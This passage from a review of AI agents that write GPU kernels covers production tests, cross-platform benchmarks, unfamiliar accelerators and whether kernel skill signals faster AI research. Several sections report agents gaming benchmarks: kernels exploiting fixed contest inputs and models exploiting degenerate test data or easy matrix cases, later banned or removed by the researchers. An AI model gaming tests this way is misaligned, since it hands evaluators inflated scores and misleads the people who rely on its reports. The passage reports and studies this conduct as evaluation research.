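2. It installed each agent's winning kernels in the models and ran real requests. It also ran each model again with its original kernels, to see how much the output varies when nothing has changed.

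If a model crashed or gave badly wrong output, the team removed the faulty kernels and tried again. The table's last column combines throughput and latency and covers only the models that ran correctly after these removals.

| Agent | Speedup on whole layers, tested alone | Models correct with all winning kernels | Models correct after removals | Speedup of those models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Kernel | 0.97 | 2 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 0.98 |
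| Claude Code | 4.74 | 2 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 1.09 |
| KDA | 3.05 | 4 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 1.13 |
| AKO | 6.48 | 1 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 1.15 |
| Codex | 2.92 | 1 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 0.96 |

Each agent also produced a second set of kernels, building the larger ones on its own smaller ones. AKO's second set had the best overall speedup, 1.25. Across both sets, only 22 of the 110 combinations of agent, set and model ran correctly without removals.

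The team identified the cause of 245 removals. A kernel removed from two models counts twice.

| Cause | Removals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed while the model was running | 127 | 52% |
| Conflicted with the compiler | 84 | 34% |
| Gave wrong output | 27 | 11% |
| Hung or failed to load | 7 | 3% |

The crashes came from sizes that the kernel test had never produced. The test used only 582 of the about 87,700 distinct cases in the recorded runs. The compiler conflicts arose because production software often runs torch.compile over the whole model. The compiler cannot trace a kernel that calls its own C++ code, and some kernels assumed a fixed batch size although the real one changes from step to step. Some of the kernels with wrong output passed every test in isolation but made the image generator produce only texture. All these failures happened even though each task closely matched the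 interface of the production module it replaced. Less careful task design would probably have caused more failures through mismatched interfaces.

An agent's kernels could also break each other. Across all agents, 26 of the 71 winning kernels for whole layers gave wrong output when the same agent's smaller kernels were active. When the agents rewrote the layers on top of their finished smaller kernels, the number of correct winners rose from 45 to 80.

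A likely reason the remaining speedups are so small is how the kernel test averages its results. The test gives every operation equal weight, however little time the operation takes in a model. It also runs each operation on at most five cases, including the smallest and the largest, so a gain at a rare size can raise the average without helping typical requests. Amdahl's law does not easily explain the small speedups, because whole layers usually account for most of a model's running time. Removals don't explain them in KDA's case either, since KDA kept 338 of the 364 kernels in its two sets.

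The gains varied widely between models. The largest were on the object detector YOLOv10, which ran at 2.2 times production speed, and the protein model OpenFold3, which ran at 1.7 times. Language-model serving stayed within 6% of production speed. Some kernels that were faster when tested alone slowed a model down. With Codex's first set of kernels installed, the throughput of GLA, a model with a less compute-intensive form of attention, fell to 0.74 times the production figure.

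Anyone choosing an agent by kernel tests alone would also have picked the wrong one. Claude Code's layers were faster than KDA's, but KDA's kernels worked in all 11 models and Claude Code's in only six. KDA runs the same Claude model with an added planning stage and a GPT-5.6 reviewer, so the extra checking probably explains why its kernels worked in more models. The speedups in the last column are hard to compare between agents because each agent's figure covers a different group of models.

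### Comparisons with kernels already in use

Alibaba's *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* also compares agent-written kernels with deployed ones, but doesn't install the new kernels in a model. Its benchmark takes 30 operations and 440 sizes from 1,303 profiles of about 20 deployed models, on clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. It weights each operation by its share of GPU time. One attention operation accounts for 36.1% of the weight, and the top five operations account for about 64%.

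Six agents wrote kernels for an unnamed chip. GPT-5.5 had the best weighted score, at 10.7% of the hardware limit. No agent beat the deployed kernels on the median operation. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest at 0.99 times their speed, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.85. The other four ranged from 0.12 to 0.33. These ratios exclude every size at which an agent's kernel was wrong, so they overstate the weaker agents' performance.

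Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were correct about equally often, but GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high when results were weighted by GPU time. Opus 4.7's median kernel reached 20.7% of the limit on operations limited by memory but only 0.9% on those limited by arithmetic, which include the most heavily used ones. GPT-5.5 reached 7.4% on the operations limited by arithmetic.

The agents had to write in FlyDSL, a language that hardly appears in their training data, so they might have done better in CUDA. The team then gave two of the models a profiler, a library of reference kernels and a fixed procedure for improving code. With this help, the models' kernels for three operations ran 1.06 to 1.31 times as fast as the deployed ones.

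Each of those results comes from a single timed run at one size. For one attention operation, that size also suited the deployed kernel poorly, and it reached only about 36% of the hardware limit. The new kernel was 1.17 times as fast. Even if an agent achieved that speedup at every size on the benchmark's most important operation, a workload that spends 36.1% of its time on that operation would run only 5.5% faster, by Amdahl's law.

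Covering many sizes is itself difficult. Chen and colleagues first had Fable 5.1 optimise 12 sizes from four operations in separate sessions, and the kernels averaged 1.18 times the speed of expert or contest-winning ones. When a single session had to cover every size of an operation, up to 100 of them, the average on the same 12 sizes fell to 0.71. KDA's tools and procedures raised it to 0.97. A company can avoid this loss by keeping a separate kernel for each important size, but it then has to pay for a session for each size and test every kernel.

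Agents also find larger pieces of a program harder to improve than single operations. *EdgeKernelBench* (2026) compared programs that language models wrote in one attempt with two production inference engines, Alibaba's MNN and NVIDIA's TensorRT. The best model beat MNN on 50.7% of single operations on a processor and 31.6% on a GPU. The best result was 14.9% on short sequences of operations and 5.3% on the most complex tasks, where no program beat TensorRT. Part of the decline may be because inference engines can fuse neighbouring operations, which gives them more room to optimise a long program. The models received no feedback, unlike the agents in the other studies.

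### Accepting a kernel only after a test in the model

One response to these problems is to test the whole program. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a convolution kernel that was faster than the original when tested alone but made the complete model slower. The kernel's advantage depended on its inputs starting outside the cache, as they did in the separate test. In the model, the previous layer had just produced those inputs, so the advantage disappeared.

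The paper describes two other ways a kernel can pass a test in isolation and fail in use. A kernel that reads past the end of its input may get a harmless value in a small test, because the neighbouring memory happens to be accessible, and then crash in a full model. A kernel can also help in only one phase of text generation. Language models first process the whole prompt (prefill) and then produce one token at a time (decode), and an attention kernel written for prefill may not speed up decode.

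The LLM4LLM system works as follows:

1. It profiles a script supplied by the user and finds the parts of the model that take the most time.
2. It records their real inputs and outputs and creates separate tasks for prefill and decode where the two differ.
3. An agent writes and tests kernels for each task.
4. The system installs each promising kernel in the model and checks the output. It accepts the kernel only if the whole workload becomes faster by a set margin.

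If $L(M)$ is the time the original model takes on the workload, $L(M[c])$ the time with kernel $c$ installed and $\delta$ the margin, the last condition is

$$\frac{L(M[c])}{L(M)}\le1-\delta.$$

All ten language-model workloads became faster, with a geometric mean speedup of 3.91x on an A100 and 6.98x on an H100. On the A100, the four transformers sped up by 1.79x to 3.03x, while the run time of the smallest Mamba model, which uses a recurrent calculation instead of attention, dropped from 626 to 28 milliseconds.

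These are real reductions in running time, but the baseline was eager PyTorch, which few companies would use to serve a language model at scale. Even the smallest transformer speedup is well above the ceiling of 1.20 in Agarwal and colleagues' profile of a 14B model. Eager PyTorch must therefore have lost time in other ways, perhaps by leaving the GPU idle between kernels, which a profile of the kernels would not include. Zeng and colleagues' attention and Mamba kernels were competitive with hand-written ones in some settings and slower in others. This fits with the small gains on language models that Oliaro and colleagues found against a baseline of production software.

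The acceptance test also covers only the user's script. Zeng and colleagues warn that different prompt lengths or batch sizes require new profiling and tests. Timing the finished model at held-out prompt lengths would show how quickly the speedup shrinks.

### Gains reported from deployed systems

Google provided an early example of a gain in real use. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its evolutionary coding agent, had improved the rules for dividing up a matrix multiplication used to train its Gemini models. The kernel became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. By Amdahl's law, these two figures fit together if the kernel took up about 5% of the training time:

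$$f=\frac{0.01}{1-1/1.23}\approx0.053.$$

Google took the input sizes from real users of the kernel. It used half of them for the search and held out the other half for testing, which makes the 23% more credible. Google made both measurements itself, on its own chips and software, so outsiders cannot repeat them. A 1% saving can be worth a lot of money on a training run of that size. The kernel was a matrix multiplication, the type of operation that Agarwal and colleagues assumed agents could not improve.

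Meta has deployed agent-written kernels more widely. *KernelEvolve* (2025), the company's account of its own system, describes kernels for the models that choose advertisements, running on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and on Meta's MTIA accelerators. Meta reports speedups of up to 17 times over PyTorch and says that development time fell from weeks to hours. The 17-fold speedup is the best result for a single kernel, so it gives little indication of how much faster a complete model became.

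For Meta, having a kernel at all can matter more than its speed. Its advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare their input data. If even one of them has no kernel for a new accelerator, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate servers and send it over the network. In one production model, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 97 milliseconds this way, compared with 61 milliseconds when the client prepared the data and contacted the accelerator directly. Meta attributes 10 to 20 milliseconds of the total to the extra network traffic. An agent that writes the missing kernel could remove that delay even if the kernel were no faster than the processor code it replaced. A benchmark based on speedups would not record this benefit.

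## Whether an agent's skill carries over to other machines and tasks

Anthropic's simulated accelerator does not exist as a chip, so a kernel that takes 999 cycles on it has no practical use. The score matters only as evidence about the agent that wrote the kernel. The agent may be able to write a good kernel for another machine even if this one cannot run there. To test this, researchers have to give the agent a different machine or task and have it start again.

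The original test measured to some extent whether an agent's skill carries over to an unfamiliar machine, because Hume invented the machine and it could not have been in early models' training data. But the machine resembles a TPU, and engineers have written for decades about the kinds of parallelism it uses. Newer models may also have been trained on the published task and its solutions, so their scores are weaker evidence of how they handle something new.

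### Anthropic's replacement tests

After Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best two-hour applicants, Hume tried the data-transposition problem. Once he had ruled out the model's shortcut, Opus 4.5 made progress but missed the most efficient solution. With a longer thinking budget it found that solution, and it could already apply the tricks for avoiding bank conflicts. Hume thinks it succeeded because engineers on many platforms have struggled with this problem, so its training data covers it well.

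For his next attempt, Hume designed deliberately strange puzzles inspired by Zachtronics programming games. In one of those games, each chip holds only about ten instructions and one or two values, so a good solution may have to use the program's current position to store information. Hume's puzzles have a similarly tiny instruction set, and a solution's score is the number of instructions it uses, with lower scores being better. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he built, which was of medium difficulty. He then wrote more, and colleagues confirmed that people who knew the puzzles less well than he did could still beat the model.

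Familiarity could plausibly explain the difference, but two problems are too few to establish that. The puzzles also have a different goal from the transposition problem and come without debugging tools. Hume does not say whether Opus 4.5 had as long a thinking budget for the puzzles as it needed for the transposition. He was also looking for a problem that the model would fail, so finding one reveals little about how common such problems are. His account ends with Opus 4.5, whose failure is poor evidence about the much stronger models released since.

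Hume reports that the original test predicted job performance. One early applicant scored far above the rest, started optimising kernels as soon as he was hired, and worked around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from university and were hired largely because of the test. But Hume gives no correlation, and Anthropic could not observe how rejected applicants would have done.

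Even if kernel speed correlates strongly with other engineering skills in people, it may not in AI models. A person who can write a very fast kernel in two hours has usually also learned to debug and design systems. A model can have one of these skills without the others, or get its score by making hundreds of attempts. In January 2026, when Opus 4.5 could already match the top applicants, Anthropic's performance engineers still had plenty of work in difficult debugging, system design and verifying correctness.

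### The same tasks on six platforms

*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same 110 PyTorch operations across six hardware platforms. Two of the manufacturers are anonymous. The agents wrote in Triton, a kernel language that compilers can translate for different chips, and had 30 minutes per operation. The table gives the percentage of operations for which they produced a correct kernel.

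| Model and agent software | NVIDIA | Moore Threads | Hygon | Iluvatar CoreX | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 92 | 93 | 88 | 83 | 89 | 96 |
| MiniMax M-2.5, Claude Code | 69 | 74 | 73 | 69 | 69 | 83 |
| Qwen3.5-27b, Claude Code | 80 | 75 | 75 | 23 | 78 | 82 |
| GLM-5.0, AutoKernel | 87 | 56 | 64 | 25 | 53 | 59 |

The systems that did best on NVIDIA also did best on most other platforms. Across 15 combinations of model and software, the rank correlation with the NVIDIA results was between 0.84 and 0.89 on four platforms, but only 0.66 on Iluvatar CoreX. Someone choosing among the last three systems in the table by their NVIDIA scores would have picked the worst two for Iluvatar.

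Part of the drop on Iluvatar comes from its software. At least 10 of the 110 operations ran into features that its compiler or libraries do not support, and the compiler sometimes hung or crashed. These problems cannot explain most of AutoKernel's fall from 87% to 25%, because Opus 4.6 solved 83% of the operations on the same platform.

Opus 4.6 wrote correct kernels on Platform A nearly as often as on NVIDIA, but its kernels ran at only 0.18 times the speed of the existing PyTorch operations, compared with 0.86 times on NVIDIA. It also used about twice as many tokens on Platform A (173 million, compared with 84 million) and took 18 hours in total instead of 9.

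Changing the source of the tasks had a similar effect. On NVIDIA's A100, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code solved 94% of 50 routines from NVIDIA's own matrix library, but its kernels ran at about half the library's speed. It solved only 68% of 50 specialised operations from vLLM, but the correct kernels ran slightly faster than the originals. Most of these results come from one run per system, and Zang and colleagues advise caution about differences below five percentage points.

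### Accelerators with unfamiliar instructions

Triton hides much of the chip from the programmer. *KernelCraft* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models without that help, asking them to write assembly code, the chip's own instructions, for three new accelerators: AMD's NPU, Google's Coral NPU and PLENA, a research design with a custom instruction set. The Cambridge-led team gave each model the documentation, a syntax checker and a tool that compared its output with the reference. The model had 15 to 25 rounds, depending on the task's difficulty.

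GPT-5.2 was the best of four models. It wrote correct code in 56 of 100 attempts on PLENA, 19 of 110 on AMD's chip and 35 of 75 on Coral. On PLENA, it succeeded in 37 of 50 attempts at single operations, 19 of 40 at combinations of operations such as attention, and none of 10 at complete transformer blocks.

The team attributes the poor results on AMD's chip partly to the chip's documentation, which yielded a prompt about a third as long as PLENA's. But Coral's prompt was as short as AMD's, and GPT-5.2 succeeded in 34 of 60 attempts at single operations there, compared with 16 of 60 for the same operations on AMD's chip. This is probably because Coral uses RISC-V, a public instruction set that is common in training data. On an ordinary RISC-V processor, GPT-5.2 solved all ten tasks, and removing the description of the instruction set did not lower the success rate.

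When the prompt included a working attention kernel for PLENA, GPT-5.2's success rate on a related form of attention also rose, from one in five attempts to four in five. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few attempts, but the result fits Hume's view that models rely heavily on problems they have seen before.

Correct code for a new chip was sometimes very slow. For one type of convolution on Coral, Google's engineers supplied hand-written kernels for comparison.

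| Problem size | Human expert (cycles) | Best agent (cycles) | Compiler (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,327 | 269,239 | 673,098 |
| 2 | 75,732 | 2,300,040 | 1,380,024 |
| 3 | 87,470 | 5,510,952 | 2,755,476 |

The agents' kernels took between 8 and 63 times as many cycles as the experts'. The agents did better where the compiler was immature. On a block that combines a convolution with two other operations, one agent moved floating-point work out of the inner loop and beat the compiler's code by a factor of up to 7.9.

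All four models in that study are now old, so Chun's experiment on the RNGD chip, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, is better evidence about current agents. RNGD's programming language was new and had few public examples. Chun notes that a similar shortage of examples had hurt GPT-5.2, whose success rate on a set of tasks was 92% in CUDA but 14% in Ascend C, the language for Huawei's chips.

Chun's agents therefore studied the chip before they tried to optimise anything:

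1. They wrote a summary of the language's manual with 716 citations and checked each one. The manual fully supported 683 of the cited claims, and the agents corrected the other 33.
2. They ran small test kernels to measure the chip. One showed that two clusters together load weights only 1.47 times as fast as one, which told the agents how much they could gain by splitting the work.
3. They recorded which forms of code the compiler rejected, along with its exact error messages.
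4. When the organisers released a new compiler during the contest, the agents retested these rules. They confirmed 78, rewrote 16 and dropped 2, and kept another 45 that they could not check.

The final kernels took 1.11 to 1.25 times the cycles that Chun estimates the chip needs just to load the weights. This left little room for improvement, so the agents had become good at programming a chip that probably appeared rarely in their training data. However, they had 12 days, while Nie and colleagues' models had at most 25 rounds. Chun never ran the system without the preparatory study, so the experiment cannot separate the study's effect from that of stronger models or more computing.

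The agents also exploited the benchmark on the new chip. They proposed kernels that relied on facts about the contest's fixed inputs, such as the word being processed always being at position 137. Chun accepted these shortcuts at first to see how far they could raise the score, then banned them as cheating, and the final kernels contain none of them. When the organisers changed the inputs, 6 of the 10 shortcuts would have failed.

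### Several GPUs at once

Large models run on many GPUs, which have to exchange data as they work. *ParallelKernelBench*, by Chan, Paek and colleagues, collects 87 problems from real programs that involve this exchange. The starting code uses PyTorch and NVIDIA's communication library. The model being tested has to replace it with a CUDA kernel that moves data directly between GPUs, so that they can calculate while the data is being transferred.

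Each model tested, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, solved fewer than a third of the problems when given one attempt at each. The paper gives conflicting figures for the speed of the kernels. The introduction says that fewer than a quarter of the correct kernels beat the baseline, but the caption to the main chart says the best model beat it on about 31% of all problems.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 problems when it could use feedback from compiling and testing to revise its code, compared with 24 when it couldn't, and 26 of its kernels beat the baseline. It stopped improving after about 20 steps. The feedback let it fix syntax errors and wrong array shapes, but it still had trouble coordinating the GPUs. Stronger models often wrote kernels that compiled but gave wrong output, or that deadlocked, with each GPU waiting for another.

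Some of the successful kernels were useful. One sped up an operation for training language models by reinforcement learning that had no optimised public version. Chan and colleagues tested only Gemini 3 Pro in an agent loop, so their results may greatly underestimate what newer agents can do with several days and a cluster of GPUs.

### Scientific kernels with hidden tests

*Omokage* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Japan's RIKEN institute, is the broadest test of recent models. It had 28 models translate 30 scientific programs from ordinary C into CUDA for NVIDIA's B300. The programs include matrix solvers, shortest-path searches and simulations that update a grid over many time steps. The agents worked in sandboxes with no internet access and no time limit, and could not see the inputs used for scoring.

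The score is the hardware limit on running time divided by the kernel's actual time, so a kernel that reaches the limit scores 1. Gemini 4 Neon had a geometric mean of 2.0 over the programs it got right, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.6. Kimi K3, the best model with downloadable weights, reached 0.32.

Scores above 1 are possible because the limit assumes the original algorithm and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Some kernels did part of the work in lower-precision number formats on faster units and then recovered the lost accuracy. Others kept grid data on the chip for several time steps instead of writing it back to memory after each step.

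The most extreme scores came from new algorithms. In one simulation, each time step depends linearly on the last and follows the same rule. A sine transform splits the grid into wave patterns, and a time step multiplies each pattern by a fixed factor $g$. If $w_1$ is the strength of a pattern after the first step, its strength after $n$ steps is

$$w_n=g^{\,n-1}w_1.$$

A kernel can therefore calculate the power directly and skip the benchmark's 238 intermediate steps. Eight models found this method. Neon scored 201 on a different simulation by using a related method.

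Such gains may be lost in real applications, which often need the intermediate states. For a three-dimensional heat simulation, Neon's kernel uses either ordinary time steps or the transform. It ran faster than the researchers' own best time-stepping program only when it could skip at least 256 steps at once. On the 24 programs where no model changed the algorithm, Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 1.61, and Neon scored 1.36.

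Claude Fable 5.2 also did well at ordinary optimisation. On the heat simulation, its program kept the time steps and ran 2.5 times as fast as EBISU, a hand-tuned expert program. It reached 73% of the speed of the researchers' own program, built with help from an earlier Claude model.

Hidden inputs did not prevent every shortcut. In an earlier round, the road map for the shortest-path task had so many zero-length links that every distance was zero. Four models exploited this and scored between 24 and 78. On another task, five models used a method that works well only for an easy class of matrices. The team replaced the inputs and ran all the agents again, and the shortcuts disappeared. The team also used a language model to look for faults in solutions that had passed the tests, and rejected 28 of them. Half of those 28 gave wrong output on inputs the task allowed.

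The hidden inputs were new, but all 30 programs come from PolyBench, a standard collection in optimisation research. Agents named the program they had been given in at least 653 of the 840 solutions. CUDA is familiar to them as well. When a broken GPU left 27 sessions unable to run code, 23 still produced a correct solution. *Omokage* is therefore strong evidence that agents can optimise programs other than machine-learning kernels on a well-known chip, but weak evidence about unfamiliar problems.

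A low score did not necessarily mean that a model lacked the skill. OpenAI's models, running in Codex, scored between 0.07 and 0.41, but they spent only 6 to 23 minutes on each program and mostly stopped without giving a reason. The four large Claude models spent two to six hours and scored between 1.0 and 1.6. Each model ran in only one company's software, so the team could not tell how much of the gap came from the models rather than the software.

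### From kernel scores to faster AI research

AI laboratories and outside evaluators use optimisation tasks as one sign of whether AI can speed up AI research. The argument from a high kernel score needs two premises, and then at least one of two further claims:

1. The score is valid, so the code is correct and really faster.
2. The skill extends to the kernels and chips that laboratories use.
3. Either faster kernels speed up research noticeably by themselves,
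4. or an agent that is good at kernels is also good at the rest of research.

Getting a valid score is possible but takes work. Even with hidden test inputs, the *Omokage* team had to repeat two tasks and reject 28 solutions. A record speedup without that kind of checking is weak evidence for any broader claim about the agent's skill.

There is fairly good evidence that the newest models' skill carries over to the chips AI laboratories use. These laboratories mostly use well-known accelerators, and they can give an agent internal documentation and working kernels, which helped in every study that measured their effect. Communication between GPUs is the largest gap in the evidence, because it matters a great deal in training and the only results here come from older models.

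The direct effect of faster kernels on research looks modest so far. AlphaEvolve's kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If computing power limits how many experiments a laboratory can run, a 1% saving allows about 1% more.

Companies report much larger numbers from their own tests. Citing Anthropic's system card for its June 2026 models, the education company Data Science Dojo reports that Claude Mythos 5 made the training of a small AI model 69.61 times as fast. This task covers a whole training program, so it is closer to research than optimising a single kernel is. But the figure depends on how slow the starting program was, and laboratories have already optimised their main training code, so it does not imply a 70-fold speedup of research.

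Skill at kernels is weakest as evidence of wider research ability, and an early experiment shows why. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven research engineering tasks in late 2024. On the "Optimize a Kernel" task, agents running o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a solution that beat those of all nine human experts who tried the task.

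Across all seven tasks, the agents' advantage depended on the time allowed.

| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts narrowly beat the best agents |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

AI agents outperformed human researchers on the kernel task in 2024, but that result alone does not show that they had overtaken humans at research in general. Kernel work suits agents unusually well because they can test an idea in seconds and get an exact score. Wijk and colleagues found that agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. They also warn that even their broader tasks have clearer goals and quicker feedback than real research, where it may take weeks to learn whether an idea was any good.

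The kernel task has also lost most of its value as a warning, because once agents beat every expert, an even faster kernel is little evidence of how close they are to doing the rest of the job. METR has since found that abilities relevant to AI research more broadly are becoming harder to measure as they grow (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

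A more direct approach is to measure how fast a laboratory is improving its models. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, according to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

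The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence again concerns tasks with clear answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

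Even so, this is much better evidence of faster AI research than any kernel score, because it measures the outcome directly. It has already affected judgements about safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.
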